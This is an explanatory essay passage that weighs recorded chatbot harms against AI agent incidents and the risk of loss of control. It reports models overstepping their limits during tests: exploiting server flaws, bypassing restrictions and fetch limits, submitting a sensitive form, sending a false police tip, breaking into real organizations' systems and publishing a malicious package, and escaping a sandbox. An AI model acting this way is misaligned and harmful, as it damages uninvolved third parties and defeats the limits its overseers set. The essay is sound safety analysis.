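By recorded harm alone, chatbots currently look worse than agents. Companies' reports of misbehaving agents describe break-ins and unwanted actions on websites, but no deaths. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

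- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, in which it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

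Anthropic had described more serious incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had asked Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and told them they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside company. A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

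Anthropic said in July that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were doing their assigned tasks, mostly on the assumption that everything they found was part of the exercise. But in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. A model can do this without having any goal beyond completing its task.

OpenAI had disclosed a similar case days earlier, in which its models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a shared software project.

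Agents have harmed fewer people than chatbots, but the harm falls more heavily on third parties. None of the three organizations in Anthropic's July report had agreed to take part in a test, and the two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusion. A bereaved family may find a chat log on a phone, but a victim of an agent may never learn that anything happened. Records of agents' actions are therefore probably less complete, and most known cases come from companies reporting on themselves.

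The comparison is also uneven because agents had fewer opportunities to cause harm, which could be the only reason they harmed fewer people. Hundreds of millions of people had talked to chatbots for years, many about their most personal problems, while companies had given capable agents access to real systems more recently and often only in tests.

### Why past harm cannot rank the two dangers

We could learn little about the risk of loss of control even from a perfect record, because loss of control depends on abilities that AI systems are still acquiring. If the chance of a catastrophe were a constant 10% a year, three years would still pass without one 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the chance were one in a million, three years without a catastrophe would be almost certain. We can hardly distinguish an enormous risk from a negligible one with such a short record, and the real chance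 is unlikely to stay constant as the systems become more capable.

The ranking by total harm depends on that difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example of suicides among ChatGPT users, that chatbots cause 8,000 additional deaths a year. In a world of about eight billion people, a one-in-a-million yearly chance that loss of control causes human extinction would also mean 8,000 deaths a year on average. A chance of one in 10,000 would mean a hundred times as many deaths as chatbots cause, and a chance of one in a billion would mean a thousandth as many. This calculation leaves out nonfatal injuries. It also leaves out future generations, whose loss many philosophers think would make extinction much worse.

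Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superhuman AI above 10%. These estimates do not settle the probability, because the technology is unprecedented and there is no past frequency to check them against. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the precautionary principle, which scientists have also applied to experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. The principle does not show that loss of control is likely, and a parent or regulator could reasonably apply it to chatbots for teenagers as well.

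For chatbots too, a count of past deaths could overstate or understate future harm. Newer models flatter people less, but they may also be more persuasive, remember more about their users and reach more people.

Testing the conditions for each danger is more useful than counting past victims. For loss of control, researchers can test whether models stop when they encounter evidence that a target is real. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model continued, a newer one concluded again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. That order is encouraging, but Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. For chatbots, companies can measure how many users would struggle to give up a model before deciding to replace it. OpenAI learned this about GPT-4o only after removing the model.
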